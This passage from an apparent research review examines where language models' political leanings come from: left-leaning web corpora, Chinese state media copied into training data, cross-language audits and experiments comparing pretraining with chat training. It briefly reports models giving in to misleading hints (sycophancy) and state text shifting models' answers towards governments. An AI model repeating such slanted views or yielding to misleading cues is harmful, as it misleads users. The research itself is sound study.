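The correlation also can't be used to identify which corpus a model learned from. Ceron and colleagues also sampled RefinedWeb and the Pile, an older open corpus. When these two were compared with the newer editions of Dolma and Dolmino used to train OLMo 3, stance scores correlated at 0.93 or more for every pair of corpora, and at 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. A model trained on any one of these corpora would match the others nearly as well. This similarity could help explain why models from different companies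 have similar politics, since their developers start from much the same web pages.

### When the labelling model makes mistakes

The measured surplus of left-leaning documents depends on how accurately the classifier labels documents. The researchers tested it on 4,434 articles from 110 US news outlets. Two annotators with postgraduate training had rated each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and a third had settled their disagreements. Of the articles the annotators rated neutral, the classifier labeled 14.1% left and 5.5% right.

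That is 2.6 mistaken left labels for every mistaken right one, close to the left-to-right ratios of 2.8 in Dolma and 3.1 in Dolmino. A corpus of neutral news would therefore appear to lean left by almost as much as the real corpora do. If 30% of Dolma resembled those neutral articles and the rest had no political content, mistakes alone would label 4.2% of it left and 1.6% right, almost exactly the published result.

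But it's unlikely that so much of Dolma resembles political news. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents from six datasets by topic. The largest groups were casual conversation, Python exercises and arithmetic problems, while "Government and Elections" made up about 2%. The classifier might also mislabel documents on other topics, such as education or culture, but there would have to be a great many of them. Mistakes that split 2.6 to 1 also couldn't produce the ratios of 6 and 12 in the post-training data, unless the classifier behaves very differently on conversations.

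Other labelling errors undercount the left. Two newer models that the researchers tried on the same articles, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, correctly labelled only half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones. Without an estimate of both kinds of error on ordinary web pages, we can't tell whether the true ratio in Dolma is nearer to 2 or to 4.

The prompt for the two newer models may contribute to the problem. It lists "death tax" as right-leaning vocabulary and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's official name in the United States, so a dry article about inheritance law could be labelled left. The prompt also defines left and right by the Democratic and Republican parties, which is an awkward fit for British newspapers such as the Guardian or the Telegraph. Party names can also mislead a labeller. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo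 Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an experiment first run on human coders and found that language models labelled political statements partly according to the party attached to them. The human coders had shown this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for centre-left and centre-right parties.

Ceron and colleagues made a separate check using human judgements of news outlets. They called an outlet left-leaning if annotators had marked more of its articles left than right, then counted the documents from each outlet's web address. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of documents in RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22%, compared with 1.09% and 0.20% in the newer edition of Dolma. In both corpora, about 85% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets.

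This is less decisive than it sounds because the list of outlets has 74 on the left and 20 on the right. A corpus that took equally from every outlet would get 79% of its matched documents from the left. The study's weighted estimate, 59% to 65%, is more informative. That is between 1.4 and 1.9 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, which agrees with the direction of the classifier's result but suggests a smaller surplus. The estimate covers only news, though, which makes up a small part of the political writing in these corpora.

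A separate audit, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), produced partly similar results. It used a language model to label C4 texts on 15 topics from the viewpoints of several personas. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In Dolma, by contrast, texts against free-market policies outnumber texts in favour by three to one. The audits used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, so they don't contradict each other outright. Still, the evidence for a left lean is stronger on social questions than on economics.

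### Supreme Court cases as a second test

A random sample works badly for narrow subjects, since 300,000 web pages may contain only a handful about where a voter can cast a provisional ballot. Xu and colleagues, whose comparison of models with US survey respondents is described in the opening section, looked for relevant documents instead. For each of their 32 Supreme Court cases, they searched the corpora for the parties' names and a few keywords, such as "lethal injection" and "capital punishment" for *Baze v. Rees*. In their version of Dolma, they collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case, all shorter than 4,000 words.

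Llama 3 70B scored each document from 1, strongly against the Court's decision, to 5, strongly in favour, or marked it as unrelated. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. Repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the documents did not significantly change the averages. This suggests that the averages did not depend heavily on chance, but it does not test the choice of keywords, since the same search produced every subset. To measure the models' opinions, the researchers asked them the survey question in six forms and took five answers to each.

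Thirty-two cases are a more reliable basis than eight policies, and they don't divide neatly into two groups. They also allow a more precise comparison. A model might correlate at 0.6 with its corpus and 0.4 with the public just by chance, so Xu and colleagues used the Williams test. It checks whether one correlation is larger than another by more than chance would explain, given that both involve the same model and cases.

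GPT-4o and both OLMo models were significantly closer to three of the corpora, Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, than to the human groups. Results for the other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest public stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference too small to be meaningful. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, which was trained on many languages, matched none of the three English corpora that most other models matched, perhaps because its views came partly from non-English text.

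GPT-4o's match with Dolma doesn't show that it learned from Dolma, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data. More likely, its corpus resembles the public ones, just as they resemble one another. Llama 3 70B was both one of the models tested and the judge of the documents. If it tends to classify texts as supporting the views it expresses, its match with the corpora will be overstated. The OLMo results avoid both problems, but even correlations of around 0.6 leave 60% or more of the variation between cases unexplained.

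### Other ways a model could come to lean left

Both studies compare existing models with existing text. Neither changed the text to see whether the models' answers changed, so something other than the text could explain the match.

The best evidence that pretraining matters is the OLMo 2 base model, which leaned left before any post-training. Something in Dolma or Dolmino must have caused this, but not necessarily the surplus of left-leaning documents. Ceron and colleagues assume that politically engaged texts influence a model more than neutral ones do. They may be right, but neutral documents outnumber political ones by about sixteen to one, and training on climate science that no annotator would call left-wing could lead a model to express support for limits on carbon emissions.

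*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias* (2024) reports that reward models, the scoring models that guide post-training, gave higher scores to left-leaning statements when trained to prefer true statements over false ones. This happened even after the researchers had removed explicitly political content from the training data. Differences in style, such as more negations in false statements, didn't seem to explain most of the effect. If truthfulness training causes it, a chat model could move left without any partisan text. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of truthfulness training from that of pretraining, because reward models start out as pretrained language models and may already have a political lean.

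The post-training data are a third possible source of the finished chat model's left lean. The preference pairs lean the same way as Dolma on all eight policies and are more one-sided on each. A chat model trained on both would lean left whichever had the greater effect.

Studies that follow a model through its training stages disagree about where bias enters. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured two kinds of bias in OLMo 3 7B. One stayed close to its pretrained level throughout, while the other grew at each later stage, raising total bias from 35.8% after training on example conversations to 51.5% at the end. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that bias on geopolitical questions enters in post-training, a finding discussed in a later section.

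Ceron and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce political bias by removing heavily political text before pretraining. This would also offer a way to test their explanation: retrain OLMo 2 without the roughly 6% of documents labelled left or right, and put the same 239 statements to the new base model. If it still leaned left, the partisan documents could not be the whole cause. Pretraining a model twice is expensive, and researchers have more often added political text to an existing model, as in the experiments with Chinese state media.

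## Chinese state media in training data

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the press, scripts some news articles. The same wording appears in newspapers, phone apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. Crawlers collect these copies, so a model can learn the government's phrasing from a site with no visible link to the government.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues use six studies to trace Chinese state media text from web pages to chatbots' answers. A government that controls the media can change a model's answers without owning or regulating the model, an effect they call institutional influence. For this to happen, the government's text has to reach training corpora, models have to learn from it, and what they learn has to change their answers. No single study covers the whole route for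 a commercial model, because the companies don't disclose their data, so the argument depends on how well the six studies fit together.

### Finding copied text in a web corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, an open corpus that combines five web-crawl collections and contains 189.5 million Chinese documents. The researchers compared these documents with two sets of state-coordinated text. One was a set of scripted news articles that some of the researchers had identified in earlier work, and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app.

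They explain the matching on their project website, in *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* A program listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and calculated how similar the list was to the list for a state article. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the web page × runs in the state article)

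A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If the page and the article each have 400 runs, they must share at least 80. If the page has 1,600 and the article still has 400, they must share at least 160. A passing quotation would therefore rarely count, but several copied paragraphs would.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was far higher in political writing and peaked at 24% for keywords about party plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. The higher figure is a better guide to a model's likely views, because the model learns what to write about the party mostly from documents that mention it. Recipes and product pages lower the overall percentage but don't give the model other views of the party.

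The researchers also note that 1.64% is about 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share of CulturaX and 16 times that of Baidu, which runs China's closest equivalent to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia ratio is high partly because Wikipedia's share is only about 0.04%. Developers who add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data would lower that ratio.

Only about 12% of the matching documents, or about 0.2% of the Chinese text in CulturaX, came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. A search by web address alone would therefore have missed most of the copied material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) did count by web address, in another multilingual corpus, FineWeb-2, and also put state media at 0.2% of Chinese pages. The close agreement is partly luck, since the two corpora differ.

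The text match finds recirculated news and study material but misses most of what the Chinese state publishes on its own sites. Two government domains, gov.cn and chinacourt.org, account for about 2.3 million pages, or 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX with reliable addresses. At most about 370,000 matches came from government and news sites combined, so at most about one in six of these government pages can have matched.

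A search for copied text also cannot find the articles that censors prevented. Suppose that, without government interference, writing about a leader would be half favourable and half critical. Suppose also that a set of 100 documents contains 24 state articles praising the leader and 76 documents by other people, 38 favourable and 38 critical.

State articles, no censorship: (24 + 38) / 100 = 62% favourable

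Censors then remove four out of five critical documents, leaving 7.6.

Censorship, no state articles: 38 / (38 + 7.6) = 83% favourable

Both: (24 + 38) / (24 + 38 + 7.6) = 89% favourable

With these invented numbers, missing criticism tilts the corpus more than added praise does. The 24% match rate could therefore understate a government's effect on the text, even for the topics where the rate is highest.

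### Testing whether models remember official phrases

AI companies may have removed state-coordinated text before training. Outsiders can't inspect their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models could recite that text.

The researchers used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and another 1,000 typical of general Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it continue, always choosing the most probable token. They then counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's ending into the real one, and adjusted the count for length. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, according to *Memorization Evidence*, another page of the project website. For an ending of 20 characters, that allows up to seven errors.

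The five models, two from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases. This matched or exceeded their rates for general web phrases.

A model is unlikely to produce a matching ending by luck, but official Chinese prose relies heavily on set expressions, so a model might predict some endings from similar sentences without having seen the exact phrase. It would still need to have been trained on a good deal of official prose. The test can't measure what share of the training data was official prose, because models memorise repeated text more easily. A slogan on thousands of pages could score highly even if it made up a tiny fraction of the corpus.

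### Adding state media to a model's training

Unlike the OLMo studies, the third study changed what a model read, which allowed Waight and colleagues to test cause and effect.

The researchers used Llama 2 13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model with publicly available weights. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* in *Fortune*, reports that they chose it because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on one of three collections: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, or general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or a baseline model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. The baseline had been trained to follow instructions but had no extra pretraining. A version no different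 from the baseline would be judged more favourable half the time.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that retraining a model on any of three collections of text made its answers more favourable. Scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese.

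The comparison with general web text matters because Llama 2 was weak in Chinese, and any additional Chinese text might have changed its answers. Scripted news had a larger effect than the web text, so its content, and not just its language, must have contributed. The web text came from the corpus in which the researchers had found the 3.1 million matches, so some of its effect may have come from copied state articles.

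*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, compares two answers to whether China is an autocracy, a question asked in Chinese. The baseline answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". That version was trained on 64,000 articles, ten times as many as were needed to reach nearly 80%.

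An 80% win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much. The score could be the same whether four answers in five used slightly warmer wording or completely reversed their position on autocracy. The experiment also gave the scripted articles an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary pretraining. As the researchers acknowledge, recently added documents influence a model more, and Llama 2 was trained on these articles last, with nothing else mixed in. CulturaX has about 480 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 in the experiment, but they are scattered among a vast amount of other text. The result is good evidence that scripted news can make a model's answers more pro-government, but the size of the effect on a large commercial model trained on billions of words of Chinese remains unknown.

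The effect also extended to questions in other languages. It was largest in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese that mainland publications use. A government's domestic press could therefore also affect answers to people who don't read its language, though less strongly.

### Asking the same question in two languages

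Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on a different corpus, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state media's influence in the models' answers. In the Llama experiment, the shift was greater for questions in Chinese than for the same questions in English. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about China's government should also be more favourable in Chinese. Comparing the same model's answers in two languages holds its developer, its size and much of its post-training constant.

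Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompts. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of the pairs. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

Language models judged a larger set of comparisons. The answer to the Chinese prompt won 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the two OpenAI models and Claude Opus the two Anthropic ones, so each judge was partly assessing its own answers. Human judges had chosen the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for GPT-3.5, close to the automated 72.6%, which suggests that the automated judge was roughly accurate, at least for that model.

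The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they might have chosen subjects on which state media is unusually one-sided. They therefore repeated the comparison with prompts from real users, from Chinese question-and-answer sites and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The answers to Chinese prompts were again more favourable. The same was true of questions about Russia and North Korea, so the difference isn't limited to how Chinese text describes China.

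A gap between languages could arise without any copied propaganda. A question in Chinese is a cue about who is writing, and many people in China may sincerely approve of their government and say so online. A model that learned from their posts would also give warmer answers in Chinese. Censorship also shapes both what people believe and what they dare to post. The comparison doesn't separate these influences from the effect of scripted news. It also measures only the difference between two answers, and the English answer isn't a neutral standard because English-language writing about China has its own slants.

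Post-training could also differ by language. Raters may have checked fewer political answers in Chinese, for example. *It's the humans, not the data*, which the next section covers, traces bias on geopolitical questions to post-training. Osmonbekov describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board that points to another kind of influence from authoritarian governments. The board asked ten commercial models, from Australia, to write criticism of political leaders. On average, they refused 34% of the requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals concerning Thailand and Cambodia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Differences this large between models, two of them from the same company, suggest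 that developers' choices contributed more to the refusals than royalist or party newspapers in the training data did.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the press explains the Chinese results, other countries should show the same pattern. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. In such a country, one government has unusually large influence over what people can publish in the language. Spanish would be difficult to test because Spanish text comes from many countries with very different press laws.

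The researchers put 6,051 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in English and in each country's language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which scores countries on how freely their media can work. The lower a country's score, the more often a model's answer in the local language was more favourable to those in power than its answer in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and in some cases the local-language answer was slightly less favourable.

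The paper stresses that this result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also be poorer and have less text online, and a model that handles Turkmen poorly might default to bland, positive answers. The Llama experiment makes it more plausible that state media has an effect, but it used only Chinese text.

Li and colleagues provide some of the missing detail about other languages. They used the State Media Monitor database to link 1,183 web addresses to state-funded or state-run outlets in 173 countries, then searched FineWeb-2 for pages from those addresses. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controlled each outlet's editorial line.

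| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Web addresses revealed only a small part of the state-coordinated text in Chinese, so the true shares could be a good deal higher. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media into the category of controlled outlets. That agency's Radio Free Asia broadcasts in Uyghur, so some of the controlled Uyghur pages may express the US government's view rather than the Chinese government's.

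State media makes up between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages in each web crawl, and its share is slowly shrinking. But controlled outlets supplied 93% of those state media pages in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Most of the recent increase came after 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while controlled outlets lost far fewer. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawlers. A newer corpus may therefore contain *Russia Today* but much less from the public broadcasters that would contradict it.

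### Repeating the tests on newer models

The *Nature* article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared in May 2026 the companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers repeated the audits on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, they used 828 questions about six countries and a panel of six language models as judges. All nine models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation across countries of −0.89 between press freedom and how much answers in the local language favoured the government.

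The repeat tests dropped questions that a model refused to answer. In the original study, a refusal usually lost to a substantive answer, so a model that refused more often in English could look biased towards China in Chinese. Dropping these questions reduces that distortion, but it also removes some of the most sensitive topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each declined more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language.

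DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show that comparing answers across languages can understate a model's bias. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly pro-government, describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". A model that repeated the official line equally in every language would score 50% and appear unbiased.

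To detect this, the researchers also compared different models in the same language. They combined all the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking chess players from the results of their games. It gives each competitor a strength *s* and estimates

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Cross-Model Audit* compared answers from 18 combinations of model and language, and the answer more favourable to China won each comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of an average model. Odds of 40 to 1 correspond to winning about 98% of comparisons. Anyone auditing a model for state influence needs to test both across languages and across models.

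The newer models also completed memorised phrases far more often than the older ones. Larger models generally memorise more, but the researchers had also changed the procedure, telling the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowing them longer answers. The rates for state phrases were still at least as high as those for general web text, and that comparison doesn't depend on the change in procedure.

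### Removing state media from a corpus

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda from its training data. As an example of official action against state media, the paper cites a Latvian regulator that restricts websites linked to Russian state-controlled outlets. The developers also filtered Russian text by topic. Russian law punishes people who contradict the official position on subjects such as LGBT rights, so even private websites are likely to carry only one view of those subjects.

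Based on the Chinese findings, a list of banned websites would catch only about an eighth of the copied material. A developer could instead use the researchers' five-word matching to remove copies wherever they appear. In the invented example above, however, removing every state article from the censored corpus would lower the favourable share only from 89% to 83%. The developer would also need to find critical writing elsewhere, such as in exile publications or translations, and decide how much of it to add.

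Cleaning the training data would also not change the documents that many chatbots search for before they answer. Li and colleagues tested how such documents affect answers, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When four models used articles from state media, their answers moved towards the claims of the country that had published them. Answers differed most between languages when a question in a country's language retrieved articles from that country's English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreign readers. Combining articles from all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but they agreed less often with Wikipedia, the study's standard of accuracy.

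A chatbot that searches can name the outlet it used, but when the same claim comes from training, the user sees no source. Brandon Stewart, who also co-wrote the *Nature* article, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Readers who would discount an argument in a party newspaper's editorial therefore have no reason to do so when a chatbot repeats it.

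## Seven models before and after chat training

*It's the humans, not the data* (May 2026), by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, compares the base and chat versions of seven open models from seven developers. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China, although one might expect a model trained on Chinese web text, which carries so much official material, to take China's side even before chat training. Five of the seven chat versions had stronger preferences than their base models. The result is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that a model's views come from its training text.

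### Swapping the countries in a dispute

Bladon and Bent used 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it enters its airspace. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked the models which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. Their main results use the 31 disputes on which answers usually reversed in this way.

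They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, listed the countries in both orders and averaged the results. The score is in log-odds:

log-odds = ln [P(China) / P(other country)]

Zero means that the model is evenly split, and a positive score favours China. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 in English. That corresponds to odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China, and isn't significantly different from an even split. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1, which is a 95% chance. The shift of 3.06 multiplied the odds by about 21. (The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where the model ended up.)

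No other Chinese model moved nearly as far:

| Model | Developer | Base score | Chat score | Odds of favouring China multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | 21 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.8 |

The three Western models (Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and the 7B model from the French company Mistral) moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent count this as a move towards the developer's country or region, so every model except Yi, six of the seven, moved in the expected direction.

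### How strong is the home-country pattern?

Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives a probability of 0.032, which is stronger evidence. But GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already learned from example conversations. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time.

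The Western chat models also disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, and most when its opponent was a country such as Indonesia, Canada or Australia. A bias towards the United States in Llama and Gemma should have produced the opposite pattern, so moving away from China isn't the same as moving towards a model's home country.

Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French. Its score for France was −1.46 in English, or odds of about 4 to 1 against, and +0.45 in French, or 1.6 to 1 in favour. The two scores are hard to compare because Mistral gave the letters A and B only 9% of its probability in English but 60% in French. Mistral stands out for how much its score changed between languages. Its preference for France in French was common, as five of the other six chat models also scored above zero, and Gemma scored higher than Mistral.

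*Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit of four chat models, offers little support for a simple home preference either. The French model Mistral rated President Emmanuel Macron no higher than the other models did. The Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the others did, but the countries it rated highest were Taiwan and Japan.

Qwen's shift is the hardest to explain away. Its preference for China persisted when the question was reworded, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the odds only from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But when Bladon and Bent asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen chose China in about half of 60 answers, because it tended to pick whichever country was listed as B. The probabilities it assigned when choosing still favoured China, but by only 2.3 to 1.

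### Prompt language and developer in 36,000 writing tasks

People ask chatbots for letters and reports far more often than they ask them to choose between A and B. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested two American and two Chinese chat models on such writing tasks. They drew 60 political issues from US and Chinese news, phrased each in three ways, and put every phrasing into 100 writing requests in both English and Chinese, for 36,000 prompts per model. After checking a language model's ratings against 500 human-labelled texts, they used it to rate each response from entirely supportive of the issue to entirely critical.

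The table uses their results for the 30 issues about China, such as Xi's approach to governance. Each figure is the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | Developer's country | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen 3 | China | −14 | +28 |

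The Chinese models were on average about 9 points more supportive than the American ones in English, and the gap was about 24 points in Chinese. Changing the language shifted every model's level of support by at least 17 points, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's by more than 40.

Lim and Röttger compared the influence of language and country of origin across all 60 issues using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of stances have the same distribution and rises as the distributions become less alike. It averaged 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin, a small but statistically significant difference. Language mattered more on many issues about China, while origin mattered more on several about the United States.

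The design separates prompt language from model origin, but it can't separate pretraining from post-training. A Chinese developer may use different web text, example conversations and raters, and all of these count as "origin". The cause of differences between prompt languages is also ambiguous, because post-training can vary by language. But OpenAI probably didn't want GPT-4o-mini to praise Xi's governance more in Chinese, so Chinese web text is the more likely cause. Lim and Röttger tested no base models that could settle the question.

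Bladon and Bent compared seven models before and after chat training, and their results contain overlooked evidence that pretraining contributes to the gap between languages. All seven base models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, seven independent models would all shift in the same direction only about once in 64 tries, although models trained on similar web text aren't fully independent. The average shift was only 0.20 larger in the chat models, a difference well within what chance could produce. So at least part of the gap seems to exist before post-training. Qwen's strong preference for China appeared only after post-training, as its base model was neutral even in Chinese, at about −0.02.

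### What each stage of training can change

There is good evidence that post-training can set a model's stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama 3 base model on two sets of examples and tracked its answers about immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while that of a supportive one rose by 15 points. The base model was the same, so the examples must have caused the difference. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed little, because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar views.

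Experiments also suggest that pretraining shapes models' biases. For *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained some copies of two base models, OLMo and T5, on OLMo's instruction data and others on T5's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by others. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the experiment shows that the base model matters, but not that the text is the reason.

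OLMo 2 leaned left before any post-training, and extra training on scripted news made Llama 2 more favourable to China's government. Pretraining and post-training can therefore both change a model's views, so the title *It's the humans, not the data* is too sweeping. The dispute is about how much each stage contributes to the views of the models people use.

### Could both accounts be right?

The two sides may have measured different things. The web is full of arguments about welfare and taxes but has little about whether Indonesia or Venezuela behaved better in a naval dispute. Post-training might matter more on topics the corpus covers less. None of these studies can test this, because none asked the same models both kinds of question. OLMo 2 would be a good candidate for such a test because its training stages are published.

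The base models' neutrality could also be a product of the test. Suppose a model picks option A three times out of four, whichever country is listed there. It scores +1.1 when China comes first and −1.1 when China comes second. These scores average to zero, so the model looks impartial even though the countries never affected its answer.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models multiple-choice questions from a US census survey. After averaging over the order of the options, they found that the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every question, even one asking whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which almost everyone answers no. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise interprets small scores on a political test with shuffled answers as a weak signal rather than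 moderate views. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that base models often listed several options or wrote text that didn't answer the question instead of choosing one.

Six of Bladon and Bent's seven base models gave at least 99% of their probability to the letters A and B, which shows that they followed the answer format but not that they compared the countries. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or lets the test detect one that already existed. They argue that Qwen's results suggest post-training creates it, because the same test found a strong preference in the chat version. But a test that works on the chat model could still miss a preference in the base model.

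A third explanation is that pretraining supplies associations and post-training determines which of them affect the answers. Bladon and Bent's test with invented countries fits this explanation. Qwen's chat version rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Alibaba is unlikely to have trained Qwen to support Zhaodong, so the preference must have spread through associations between names and nationalities, and most of a model's chances to learn those come in pretraining.

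### How economics answers changed views on crime

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset, shows how far such associations can spread a preference. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones, all in dry academic prose.

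The right-leaning version moved right and the left-leaning version moved left on subjects their training answers never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment. The right-leaning version also became more likely to turn right at an imaginary fork in the road. When asked open questions about various social groups, it gave extreme answers in 28% of samples, while the original model gave none. Ordinary business material had similar effects. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

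GPT-4.1 couldn't have learned a view on prison sentences from answers about tax, so it must already have associated the two. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but usually much less of the shift on other subjects. Training therefore strengthened the associations beyond what a few examples could evoke.

The effect was weaker under other conditions. Google's Gemma 3 moved about a fifth as far to the right as GPT-4.1 and half as far to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant training, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning one kept a significant shift on only two of ten subjects. A commercial developer's post-training covers far more subjects, which should dilute the effect further. GPT-4.1 had been through post-training before the experiment,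 so the results can't show at which stage it learned that views on tax and crime go together.

Still, the result suggests that a developer could change a model's country preferences by accident. Example conversations that never mention China might have a tone or assumptions that the model associates with one side. Bladon and Bent's data don't show whether the result was such a side effect or a deliberate choice by Alibaba.

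Researchers could look for hidden associations inside a base model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used this approach to study a different weakness, the tendency to give in to misleading hints. They sorted prompts by whether the chat model had given in, ran them through the base model, and checked whether its internal activity differed between the two groups. In four of five model families, the base model rarely gave in and the difference in internal activity was weak, so post-training had apparently created most of the tendency.

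The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model gave in more often than its chat version. Alibaba had used earlier Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may therefore already show some effects of post-training, which makes it hard for either side to use as its main example.

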